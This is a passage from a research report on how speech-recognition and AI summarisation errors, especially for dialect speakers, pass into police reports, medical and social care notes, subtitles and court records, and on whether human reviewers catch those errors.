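The software had the most trouble attributing speech to the right person when several people were talking. It did noticeably better on the wording, but if the editors started from its drafts, any wrong word they missed would have counted as correct. Piza and Reid did not set out to compare dialects, and their results do not show whether the software attributes some groups' words to the wrong person more often.

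A reader would notice if the transcript attributed "You're under arrest" to the suspect, but might miss a wrong speaker label on "I was by the door when he fell", which an officer, a witness or a suspect could have said. Piza and Reid consider the software suitable for searching large collections of footage, but not for replacing human transcribers where it matters who spoke.

### How a summary can remove the remaining clues

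A faulty transcript often contains clues to its errors, such as an odd phrase or an answer that does not fit the question. A language model that writes a report from the transcript can remove these clues. Suppose a Newcastle woman says her neighbour "wanted compensation, two thousand pounds", and the software writes "conversation" for "compensation", as Rev AI did on Tyneside. A careful reader might wonder about "wanted conversation, two thousand pounds". But a language model told to write clearly could turn it into "The neighbour wanted to talk to her about £2,000". The report would no longer mention compensation, and nothing in the sentence would look wrong.

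Errors about who is speaking can also read as plausible. If the transcript attributes a witness's remark to the suspect, the model may write in the report that the suspect "stated" it and adjust the surrounding sentences to fit. This can remove a sudden change of viewpoint that might have shown, in the transcript, that someone else was talking.

Axon's engineers acknowledge in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that the transcripts behind the company's reports are unreliable, because background noise and overlapping voices can cause the software to assign part of one person's speech to another. In their evaluation, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with the help of Axon's system. The assisted reports scored higher for coherence (4.05 against 3.75) and terminology, and about the same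 for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

None of these categories measured whether a report matched the recording. A report can be coherent even when it relies on a wrong word, so a higher coherence score does not show that the system corrected the transcript's errors. Coherence may even make those errors harder to find.

Officers must fill in the gaps in a draft, which gives them a reason to read it and add what the microphone missed. But a wrong word that fits the story leaves no gap to draw their attention to the error.

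Automatic summaries can also leave things out. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products that draft medical notes from conversations. Researchers playing patients and junior doctors read out 11 scripts based on real appointments. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 contained errors. There were 127 errors in total, and 88 were omissions. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions may be the hardest errors for a doctor to notice. A doctor can recognise a false statement by reading it, but has to remember the appointment to notice an omission. The test did not separate speech recognition errors from summarising errors, although reading from edited scripts probably made recognition easier than in a real appointment.

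*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries of automatic transcripts with summaries of human ones to isolate the effect of recognition errors. The conversations were in African-accented English, and many were medical. A language model judge scored the summaries of automatic transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average, and the researchers warn that such summaries can lose critical health information. But a standard measure of similarity in meaning showed no significant difference. An organisation that relied on that measure alone could conclude that transcription errors had no effect on its summaries.

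Summaries by language models can still be useful. Medical experts in the same study preferred the best ones to summaries that other experts had written, mainly because the models' summaries included more of the key facts. Some clinical products also let doctors check a summary against the recording. But Schellmann found that one product built on Whisper, with more than 30,000 medical users, deleted the audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory.

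## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

In a 2018 study of dictated medical notes, trained transcriptionists removed more than nine in ten of the speech recogniser's errors. Reviewers can do worse in less favourable conditions. In an experiment at the University of York, most participants failed to correct an error that had turned a speaker's "no" into "I know". Reading a wrong word makes people more likely to hear it, and some reviewers approve a text without checking it properly. Very inaccurate drafts take the longest to correct, so reviewers need the most time for the speakers whom software transcribes worst.

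### The best evidence for review

Many American doctors dictate their notes. In one common arrangement, software transcribes the dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrects the draft, and the doctor reviews and signs it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues compared the three versions of 217 notes by 144 doctors. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

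| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut total errors by 94% and clinically significant ones by 91%. The doctors then removed 29% of the remaining errors but 49% of the remaining clinically significant ones, so their medical knowledge seems to have helped them catch the more serious errors.

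These reviewers had several advantages. The transcriptionists corrected dictation professionally and worked from the recording. Each recording had one speaker, who was dictating a document. The final reviewer had spoken the words and knew the patient. A police interview has only one of these advantages, the recording, and the person who checks the transcript is rarely the person whose words are in doubt.

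How an organisation arranges its review can matter more than the quality of the draft. Zhou and colleagues studied notes from two health care organisations that used the same software. One had slightly worse drafts (7.6 errors per 100 words against 6.6) but fewer errors in its signed notes (0.2 against 0.6).

The true error rates after review may be somewhat higher than the study found. Students made the reference transcripts by listening to each recording with the transcriptionist's version available. If a student accepted a wrong word from that version, the researchers would have counted it as correct. Errors were also hard to find for the annotators who counted them. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators identified 329 errors between them, but only 171 were on both lists. Most of the others were minor.

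Some errors that survived review were serious. One signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". In another, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN" and neither reviewer restored it, so the note read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain. Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the drafts and 41% of those in the signed notes, which suggests reviewers found them a little harder to catch than other errors.

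Zhou and colleagues compared doctors by sex, age and specialty, but not by accent. Their results show that review can work very well, but not whether it works equally well across accents.

### Correcting someone else's words

The York experiment was closer to what a police reviewer does. Harrington told the House of Lords that participants received an automatic transcript and had to find and correct its errors. One speaker said "But yeah, no", which the software transcribed as "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected it.

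"No" and "know" sound the same, so a participant who listened for the last word on the page would have heard it. To find the mistake, they had to notice that the speaker had said "But" rather than "I", both short words that are easy to miss in quick speech. The error also made sense, so they would have had no reason to suspect it from the wording.

The 40% figure describes one phrase. Harrington adds that participants left many other errors uncorrected, including some that changed the meaning, but her evidence gives no overall rate, number of participants or results by accent. The news page of FSS@York (2026), the university's forensic speech science group, lists no paper on the experiment up to March 2026, but it describes a project that pairs speech recognition with a correction procedure for Punjabi English, which could help to supply the missing results. The experiment shows that most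 people can miss a serious error even when told to look for errors, but not how often police reviewers would miss one or whether they would miss more in some accents.

Reviewers also do worse under time pressure. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* describes groups of people who corrected live captions together. They cut the word error rate (WER) from 9.3% to 6.2%, removing only a third of the errors. Fifteen participants mentioned trouble following the video again after stopping to make a correction. An officer editing a draft at a desk can pause the recording, but may not have time to at the end of a long shift.

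Individual reviewers differ widely too. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), 12 transcribers each had 20 minutes to correct automatic transcripts. The share of edits that improved the WER ranged from 29% to 85% across transcribers. Those who made the most changes were not consistently better or worse than the rest, so speed was a poor guide to quality. A police force that counts how many transcripts each reviewer finishes, or how many edits they make, would therefore learn little about the transcripts' accuracy.

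### How a transcript changes what listeners hear

A reviewer who plays the recording may still not hear the mistake. Fraser (2017), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, used a covert recording from an Australian murder trial to test the effect of priming. A detective had transcribed one phrase as "At the start we made a pact", and that transcription played a crucial part in the guilty verdict. Fraser and Stevenson (2014) showed in *The power and persistence of contextual priming* that the transcription was wrong.

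Fraser asked 76 native English speakers to transcribe a minute of the recording with no hints. Nobody wrote anything like the detective's phrase. She then asked 39 of them to find it, and 11 said they heard it, or thought they did, where the detective had.

The other 37 had to find "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up because it vaguely fitted the rhythm of another passage. Only one of the 76 had written it without a hint, though 19 others had written "bank account". Once Fraser suggested the full phrase, all 37 located it, and 25 said they definitely heard it. The made-up phrase probably worked better than the detective's because it matched the sounds more closely. If so, speech recognisers' errors should prime listeners effectively, since the software chooses words that fit the sound reasonably well.

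The suggestion also affected what participants wrote for other parts of the recording. Before it, 2 of the 76 participants had written "bank" in the opening 15 seconds, where the made-up phrase did not belong. Afterwards, 11 of the 30 who transcribed the recording a second time wrote it there. One wrong phrase in a draft could change how a reviewer hears the sentences around it.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, examined whether an alternative wording protects listeners from priming. They used a 1994 emergency call in which a New Zealander, David Bain, reported finding his family dead. He was convicted of the murders, but before his retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the call. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, the court had the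 passage cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

Fifty students listened to part of the call in three rounds, replaying it as often as they liked in each. They had no hint in the first round. In the second, half of them read that some people hear "I shot the prick", and in the third, that some people hear "I can't breathe". The other half got the same suggestions in reverse order.

No student heard the officer's phrase without a hint. After reading it, about half of each group heard it, including students who had confidently accepted "I can't breathe" a few minutes earlier. In the group that saw the officer's phrase first, nearly everyone who accepted it expressed confidence, and all but one of them changed their minds after the next suggestion. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the words are there. Courts often rely on it, because lawyers and judges check a disputed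 transcript by listening for its words.

The officer's phrase may also have made "I can't breathe" harder to hear. Of the students who read "I can't breathe" first, 84% were persuaded by it, compared with 68% of those who had already read the officer's phrase. With 25 students in each group, the difference is only four people, so it could be chance.

Text also seems to make listeners less willing to say that they cannot tell. With no hint, 19 of the 50 students reported hearing no words in the breathing, but after one suggestion only seven did. People who transcribe from scratch are more cautious. Harrington (2026), in *Transcription in noise*, asked 135 people without linguistic training to transcribe short extracts of standard southern English at three levels of noise. As accuracy fell from 84.4% to 49.4% of words, missing words rose from 57% to 73% of the errors. Many people evidently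 preferred leaving a word out to guessing. A recogniser's draft already has guesses in many of these places, and the reviewer may then hear the guessed words.

Both of Fraser's priming experiments used very indistinct audio. In a clear interview, the sounds rule out most wrong wordings, so priming should be weaker. But a clear recording can still be hard for some listeners to understand, as it was for the Philadelphia court reporters. A reviewer who reads "Ben" in the draft may hear the name both because the draft suggests it and because they do not know the stressed "been" of African American English (AAE). Priming may therefore do more damage to the transcripts of dialect speakers, even when the recording is clear. An experiment could test this by giving the same draft sentences, with the same errors, to reviewers who know the dialect and reviewers who do not.

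### Reviewers who do not check

Priming affects reviewers who play the recording, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can keep reviewers from playing it at all. The best figures come from medicine, where "AI scribes" listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned in 2025 that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they use these tools.

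In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors signed nearly 15% of the AI-drafted notes unchanged. They changed a median of 9% of the words, and 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors. The errors included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it and an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) summarises these results, which appeared in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in 2026.

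A doctor may read a draft note and leave it unedited because it needs no changes. Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and that doctors sign 15% of all drafts unedited, whether or not they are right. About 8 in every 1,000 notes (0.053 × 0.15) would then enter the record unedited with a serious error. If doctors instead read the drafts carefully and left only the good ones unedited, the number would be close to zero. The share of unedited notes could be 15% in either case, so it is not enough to tell which is happening.

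An edit also does not prove that the doctor checked the facts, since Zhou and colleagues found that doctors made stylistic changes to a third of the dictated notes. Their study also has more direct evidence of careless signing. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Doctors could notice these marks without replaying the audio, yet 16 of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still had them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. Delay may have contributed, since half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature.

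Bala argues that accurate software makes the problem worse, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find. The pilot did not test this, but if it is true, the software's accuracy for one group would make reviewers more likely to miss errors for another. A reviewer who mostly handles transcripts of standard English might see few errors, come to trust the software, and then give a Newcastle speaker's transcript the same quick look.

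People can also trust a human typist's work too much. Haworth told the Public Services Committee that most lawyers assume someone has checked a police transcript, although her research found no system for checking them. She had assumed the same when she was a barrister.

Automation bias and priming need different remedies. Planted errors like those in Wheat Ridge, or a log of whether the reviewer played the audio, could expose a reviewer who does not check. Neither would help a conscientious reviewer who plays "But yeah, no" and, primed by the transcript, hears "Yeah I know".

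Some programs try to direct reviewers' attention by marking words to which the recogniser gave low confidence scores. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* tested these scores on several recognisers and with 36 users. More accurate transcripts had higher scores, but when used to find individual errors, the scores either missed many or flagged many correct words. They are likely to miss plausible errors, because a wrong word that fits both the sound and the sentence can get a high score. A reviewer who checked only the marked words could overlook all of these errors.

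### The time it takes to correct a bad draft

Correcting an automatic draft is not always faster than transcribing from scratch. For *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur (2015) hired 160 online workers to transcribe one-minute clips of talks. One group typed from scratch, and nine groups corrected drafts with word error rates (WERs) from 15% to 55%. Every final transcript had to have a WER below 10%.

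Correcting the draft was faster than typing everything from scratch when the draft's WER was below about 30%, and slower above that. Drafts with a WER of around 45% took the longest to correct. With worse drafts, 42.5% of workers saved time by deleting large parts of the text and starting again. Few did this with drafts in the middle range. In a later paper, Gaur and colleagues warn that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too inaccurate to be useful.

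The 30% threshold matters for fairness because the same recogniser can be below it for one group and above it for another. In the 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues, the average WER was below 30% for white speakers and above it for Black speakers, so an editor would have saved time on a typical white speaker's draft and lost time on a typical Black speaker's. The threshold matters less for the best recent systems, which are well below 30% for both groups. It still matters for Emirati Arabic and for conversations like the nurses' home visits, where even the most accurate systems tested had WERs above 30%.

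The exact threshold will vary with the task. Gaur made the drafts worse by limiting how thoroughly the recogniser searched for the best wording, and errors caused by dialect may be easier or harder to correct. The workers were also not professional transcribers. But a reviewer will generally need longer to fix more errors, so whoever handles the speakers the recogniser transcribes least accurately will have to spend the extra time.

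Gaur's workers had to reach a fixed standard, so bad drafts took them longer to correct. Most organisations give reviewers a fixed amount of time, so bad drafts leave errors in the record. Suppose the drafts of two hypothetical 1,000-word interviews contain 50 and 150 errors. If the reviewer has time to correct 40 errors in each, 10 remain in the first and 110 in the second. The second transcript had three times as many errors as the first before review and has eleven times as many afterwards. If the reviewer corrected 80% of the errors in both, 10 and 30 would remain, and the ratio would still be three. Review narrows the ratio only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors in the worse transcript.

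The general formula is simple. Let e be a group's error rate in the draft and r the share of those errors that reviewers remove. Leaving aside any errors that the reviewers add, the ratio between groups A and B after review is

(e_A / e_B) × (1 − r_A) / (1 − r_B)

When reviewers correct most errors, as in the medical study, small differences in correction rates between groups have large effects on the errors that remain. If reviewers remove 94% of one group's errors and 88% of another's, they leave 6% and 12%, which doubles the ratio of the second group's errors to the first's. An organisation that reported only its overall correction rate would not see this.

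Even a good draft takes time to check properly. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found that editors needed more than three hours to correct an hour of speech. They spent far more of this time reading through the text than fixing errors, so the researchers estimated that working from even a perfect draft would be only about 4% faster than fully manual work. Police reviewers would do less polishing than parliamentary editors, who prepare speeches for publication. Still, a force that expects software to save most of the time it spends on verbatim transcripts should check whether its reviewers still listen to the whole recording.

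Where drafts are very poor, an organisation could have someone type the transcript from scratch. This would avoid priming and save time. It would help AAE speakers only if the typist knew the dialect, as the Philadelphia results show.

### Choosing reviewers and giving them the right material

Adding reviewers helps less when they all start from the same draft, because the same wrong words prime them all and their chances of catching an error are not independent. With independent chances of 40% each, two reviewers would correct "Yeah I know" 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²) and three would correct it 78%. A supervisor who reads the corrected text without the recording has almost no chance of finding an error that makes sense.

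A second person could instead transcribe the important passages without seeing the draft, and software could mark where the two versions differ. This would follow the advice in Harrington's evidence that people who check a transcript should know neither the case nor anyone's suggested wording. The second transcriber would probably not repeat the software's mistake of writing "Yeah I know", and a reviewer could listen again wherever the versions differ. Both versions could still contain the same mistake, because a transcriber who does not know AAE might also write "Ben", so the second transcriber should know the speaker's dialect.

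An officer who was at the scene knows things that an independent transcriber does not, but that knowledge can mislead as well as help. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting the independent transcriber finish first and then asking the officer about the passages that remain unclear. The officer's answer should be recorded as the officer's account, so that later readers do not mistake it for evidence from the recording.

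The speaker may be the best person to check a transcript. In the medical study, doctors checking their own words caught about half of the clinically significant errors that professional transcriptionists had missed. In England and Wales, the defence receives the police transcript and can compare it with the recording, but a suspect may not remember the exact words and has an interest in how they are transcribed. Even so, when a suspect disputes a line, someone should replay that part of the recording.

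The most careful methods take a great deal of time. Harrington's evidence cites an estimate that experts need 60 to 100 minutes to transcribe each minute of an indistinct recording. A police force couldn't do that for every interview, but it could do it for the few sentences on which a charge depends. It would have to choose them by their importance to the case, because checking only the sentences that look wrong would miss plausible ones like "Yeah I know".

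## How transcription errors change judgments about the speaker

Transcription errors can lower people's opinion of a speaker, even one they can hear. In a 2026 experiment, viewers rated speakers about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the subtitles were faulty. The drop was similar for Indian English and American voices, so a group that gets more faulty subtitles would receive lower ratings even from viewers who treat both accents alike. In social work, policing and the courts, errors can also change what people believe someone said. No study seems to have traced dialect-linked errors through to real verdicts, diagnoses or hiring decisions.

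### Faulty subtitles and lower ratings

In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) set out to separate the effect of subtitles from the effects of a speaker's accent and appearance. They took one-minute clips from four TED talks in India, in which young South Asian men described starting a business. They used voice software to give each clip two new soundtracks, one in Indian English and one in American English, so viewers saw the same man say the same words in one accent or the other.

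The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven services the researchers tried, with an average word error rate (WER) of 31%. Google Meet transcribed both soundtracks of each clip, and the researchers used the transcript with more errors for both, so the subtitles were equally bad for the two accents. In one clip, "I left my corporate job" became "I met my pocket job".

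The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. They recruited 250 American adults online and excluded 43, most of whom had failed an attention check or guessed the purpose. Each of the remaining 207 watched two clips with the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones, in random order. Participants then rated how clear and knowledgeable the speaker was, and how clear and genuine the content seemed.

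| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian English voice | 3.98 | 3.48 | 0.50 |
| Speaker, American voice | 3.88 | 3.43 | 0.45 |
| Content, Indian English voice | 4.21 | 3.87 | 0.34 |
| Content, American voice | 4.26 | 3.80 | 0.46 |

When the subtitles contained errors, viewers thought the speakers less knowledgeable as well as less clear. The experiment does not show whether viewers blamed the speakers for the errors or found the talks harder to follow because the subtitles didn't match what they heard. An earlier experiment by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues found that subtitle errors had no effect on opinions of the speaker or the content. But it compared different speakers, and differences in their looks and delivery may have hidden an effect.

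When subtitle quality was equal, accent did not significantly affect the ratings or the size of the drop. This is only weak evidence that viewers ignore accents, because the two accents sounded similar. In a preliminary test, listeners rated the voices on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a standard American accent. The Indian English voices averaged 18, and the voices meant to sound American averaged only 27.

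The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of accent on the speaker's penalty ran from about −0.24 to 0.24 points, so the penalties for the two accents could have differed by about half the size of the penalty itself. A stronger accent, or a dialect that attracts more prejudice, might produce a different result.

### Equal treatment with unequal results

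The average drop for the two voices was 0.475 points. In a hypothetical case where faulty subtitles reach 40% of the speakers in one group and 10% in another, the first group would lose an average of 0.19 points (0.4 × 0.475) and the second about 0.05 (0.1 × 0.475). The first group would end up about 0.14 points behind even though every viewer treated the two groups identically.

That gap looks small because it is an average over people who lost nothing and people who lost nearly half a point. Suppose every candidate for a job would score 3.9 with accurate subtitles, and the employer interviews anyone who scores above 3.7. Faulty subtitles would lower a candidate's score to about 3.4, so the employer would turn away everyone who received them, which is 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. The employer's staff already ignore accents in this example, so training them to do so would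 make no difference.

The illustration assumes that one group gets more faulty subtitles. Kadoma and colleagues did not find this with their own clips, where Google Meet got about 31% of the words wrong for both voices. The evidence that some groups get more errors comes from tests on real dialect speakers, such as the 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues. The best recent recognisers make far fewer errors than Google Meet did in Kadoma's experiment, so their subtitles would probably cause a smaller penalty.

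Kadoma and colleagues say the effect could matter in recorded job interviews. Applicants answer set questions on video, and a hiring manager later watches the recordings with automatic subtitles. An applicant may never see those subtitles, so they would not know to complain about them.

Many of the errors in the experiment were obvious, and viewers could hear the correct words. A plausible error in a written transcript could change how readers judge the speaker's honesty. If "I can't remember" becomes "I can remember", the speaker still seems fluent, but someone who reads it beside a refusal to answer may think the speaker is being evasive. The experiment did not test such errors, which could do more damage than a half-point drop in a rating.

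### False statements in care records

Many British social workers now use software that records conversations and drafts case notes. According to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Imogen Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studied these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, with some managers and technical experts.

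One social worker described a draft that referred to suicidal ideation, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned any. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said the social worker had removed the passage before the note reached the authority's system. He was speaking at *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar for people who work in children's care. However, some accounts of the study suggest that such errors ended up on file. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, refers to false warnings in official records.

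If the passage had stayed in the note, a family court might have read it as evidence that a parent could not keep a child safe. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE describes how the parent could then tell the court "I didn't say that" after the software had deleted the audio, as some tools do within 30 days. The court would have to choose between the parent's word and the note.

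Lefley adds that the lack of a recording could also help a parent who did say something damaging and now denies it. Once a court knows the software sometimes invents statements, it has a reason to doubt accurate notes too.

A draft can also mislead through what it emphasises. Bruff gave the example of notes that mentioned the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted them to describe the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Even if every statement in such a note were true, a manager who had not met the family might underestimate how unhappy the child was.

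The interviews do not show how often any of this happens. Participants were confident they caught the errors in their own notes, but some said they saw possible AI errors in their colleagues' work. One social worker might check a draft line by line, while another would spend two minutes looking for glaring mistakes. Parker accepts that, with responsible use, the drafts may be at least as good as an overworked social worker's notes.

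There is also nothing to suggest that dialect caused the false reference to suicide, although CASCAIDr's (2026) summary of the study lists errors in transcribing accents and dialects among the problems that social workers reported. The local authorities mostly measured how much time staff saved. According to CASCAIDr, almost no systematic evidence shows whether the tools make decisions about care more or less fair.

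### Police reports that reviewers doubted

Police reports influence many decisions before a trial, including pretrial detention and plea bargains, and are often the only official account of an incident (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*). A supervisor who doubts a report can send it back before a prosecutor relies on it.

The blind comparison in which senior officers rated Draft One reports as less accurate gives some idea of how well this check works. The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, and colleagues (2026) collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. The 92 reviewers held the rank of sergeant or above and had spent an average of nearly 22 years approving reports.

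Adams, quoted by the ACLU, says the difference was enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th. Although the reviewers thought the AI-assisted reports were less accurate, they approved about 22% of reports whether or not the officer had used AI.

The accuracy result is only suggestive. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). But Adams and colleagues compared the reports on six qualities, which gave them six chances to find such a gap, and they found no reliable difference in the overall score.

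The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities. If AI made no difference and the six ratings were independent, all six differences would be in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But the ratings are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on several qualities at once.

Adams and colleagues compared reports written with and without AI, so their results cannot show whether AI makes reports less accurate for speakers of particular dialects. Axon (2024) says its studies of Draft One could not detect a significant racial difference in mistakes, omissions or the number of incriminating words. This counts against a large racial gap, but a small study can easily miss a moderate one, and Axon sells the product. Race is also only a rough guide to dialect, so a problem that affected only the speakers with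 the most dialect features could disappear in an average for everyone of the same race.

### "Give me a lawyer dog"

American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. When detectives questioned Warren Demesme about alleged sexual misconduct with minors, he told them "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog", and they carried on. In 2017, he asked the Louisiana Supreme Court to exclude statements he had made to them, but the court refused to take up his case. In a separate opinion, Justice Scott Crichton called the remark an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" and concluded that it did not oblige the detectives to stop (Crichton (2017), in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*).

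"Dog" here is a form of address, like "man" or "mate". Commentators wrote about the missing comma. Above the Law, a legal news site, blamed a "clearly incorrect transcript" that should have had "dawg", though "dog" and "dawg" are two spellings of the same spoken word. Evaluators usually ignore punctuation, so "lawyer dog" would have a WER of zero against the reference transcript "lawyer, dog". A recogniser that transcribed every word correctly could have produced the text Crichton quoted.

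It is less certain that Crichton misread it. He did not say which part of the remark was ambiguous. He noted that Demesme had begun with "if y'all think I did it", and he cited a US Supreme Court case in which "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not a clear enough request. He may have thought that Demesme was asking for a lawyer only if the detectives believed he was guilty. But he also put "lawyer dog" in quotation marks, as though it were the thing Demesme had asked for, which makes a misreading plausible too.

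The case is also weaker evidence about courts in general than its fame suggests. The court voted 6–1 but issued no majority opinion, as Lowering the Bar's *Of Course There Was a Comma in “I Want a Lawyer Dog”* (2017) points out. Only Crichton gave reasons. The trial court and the appeal court had already refused to exclude the statements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). Simple Justice's *Short Take Leave the Dawg Out of It* (2017) argues that the court did not rule against Demesme over a comma, and nothing in Crichton's opinion shows that the other justices in the majority shared his view of the phrase.

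### When the transcript itself is wrong

A Michigan case in 2026 also concerned the right to counsel, but this time the transcript was wrong. Prosecutors gave the court an AI transcript of a police interview, which quoted a man named Smith as saying "But I need to have an attorney here". *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) reports that Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

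The software got one word in eight wrong, a WER of 0.125, and turned a question into something close to a demand. Nothing in the text would have alerted a reader to the error. eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) reports that Berg refused to exclude the interview. The mistake would have helped the defendant, so transcription errors do not always harm the person speaking. There is also no sign that dialect caused it.

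The two cases need different remedies. Better software might have prevented the error in Smith's transcript, and playing the recording corrected it. Neither would necessarily have helped Demesme, because his intonation might have made the meaning clearer only to a listener who knew that "dog" could be a form of address. A note from someone familiar with the usage would have helped more. An audit that counted only wrong words would find the error in Smith's transcript but miss the problem with Demesme's, which had no wrong words.

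Transcripts can also mislead a judge by attributing accurately transcribed words to the wrong speaker. In July 2026, Indiana appeals judge Paul Felix noted in a footnote that an official trial transcript had attributed several lines to the wrong speaker. Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026) says that generative AI was probably responsible, though Prevail promotes its own transcription process as a way to catch such errors.

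### How far researchers have followed the errors

A transcription error changes a decision only if it affects words that matter, the reader believes the transcript, and the false belief changes what the reader decides. In an invented example, 6% of one group's interviews and 2% of another's contain an error in a crucial passage. If readers believe half of these errors, and one in five of those beliefs changes the decision, the errors change 6 decisions per 1,000 in the first group (0.06 × 0.5 × 0.2) and 2 per 1,000 in the second. Researchers know a good deal about how often errors occur but very little about how often they change a decision.

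Medical studies tend to examine the doctor's note, not how its readers judge the patient. Using simulated appointments, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) found that the patient's accent made no significant difference to the total number of errors in an AI scribe's output. Most of the errors were omissions. This is some of the better evidence that unequal recognition need not lead to unequal notes, since a summary leaves out most of what people say, including many of the misheard words.

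A total can still hide important differences because it counts a missing pleasantry the same as a missing allergy. The simulations also lacked the noise and interruptions of a busy clinic. Draper and colleagues found that the scribe was much less accurate for speech with a phonological impairment, which affects a person's use of speech sounds.

Errors can also arise before the software is involved. In simulated appointments in English and Spanish, Rabotin and colleagues (2026) found that AI scribes reproduced interpreters' mistakes in the clinical notes. A doctor who later reads such a note may take the interpreter's mistake for the patient's own account. The experiments tracked the errors only as far as the notes, so they don't show whether a doctor would have made a different diagnosis.

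*La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, that AI scribes get drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients are often the ones who notice. It also cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says that errors are more likely when a patient has a poor command of English. Those patients may also find it harder to read the note and challenge the errors in it.

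Some employers use software that transcribes a recorded interview and then scores the applicant from the text. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) examines unequal recognition in this setting. Kadoma and colleagues cite it as evidence that the transcripts contain more errors for applicants with non-standard accents. Whether those errors lower an applicant's score depends on how the program scores the text. A program that relies on the length of an answer or its general topic might be little affected by a few wrong words, while one that checks for particular technical terms could penalise an applicant whose terms were transcribed wrongly. The applicant would lose the job only if the lower score also changed the employer's choice.

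The evidence on how transcription errors affect verdicts comes mostly from individual cases. To measure the effect in real trials, researchers would need the recordings, accurate reference transcripts and the outcomes of many similar cases. They would still struggle to isolate the effect of one wrong sentence, because juries weigh it with everything else they have heard and do not usually explain their verdicts.

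An experiment with mock jurors would be more practical. Researchers could take real errors from transcripts of several dialects and have some participants read the faulty version of a statement and others the correct one. Playing the recording to half of each group would show whether hearing the speaker corrects false beliefs created by the transcript. If the participants also judged guilt, the researchers could see how often an error such as "can" for "can't" changes the verdict, and whether the errors typical of one dialect do so more often than those of another.

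## How transcription errors affect oversight of police and of voice-based AI

Police departments record far more body-camera footage than anyone can watch. Software that searches transcripts of this footage can find misconduct that would otherwise be missed. But body cameras record officers' speech much more clearly than that of the people they stop. In a 2023 test, a speech recogniser trained on police recordings got about one word in eight wrong for officers and nearly one in two for members of the public. Software that uses such transcripts to select footage is more likely to detect what an officer said than how a civilian answered, and usually nobody checks the footage it doesn't select. Text logs of AI agents that talk to people have a similar weakness.

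### Footage that nobody watches

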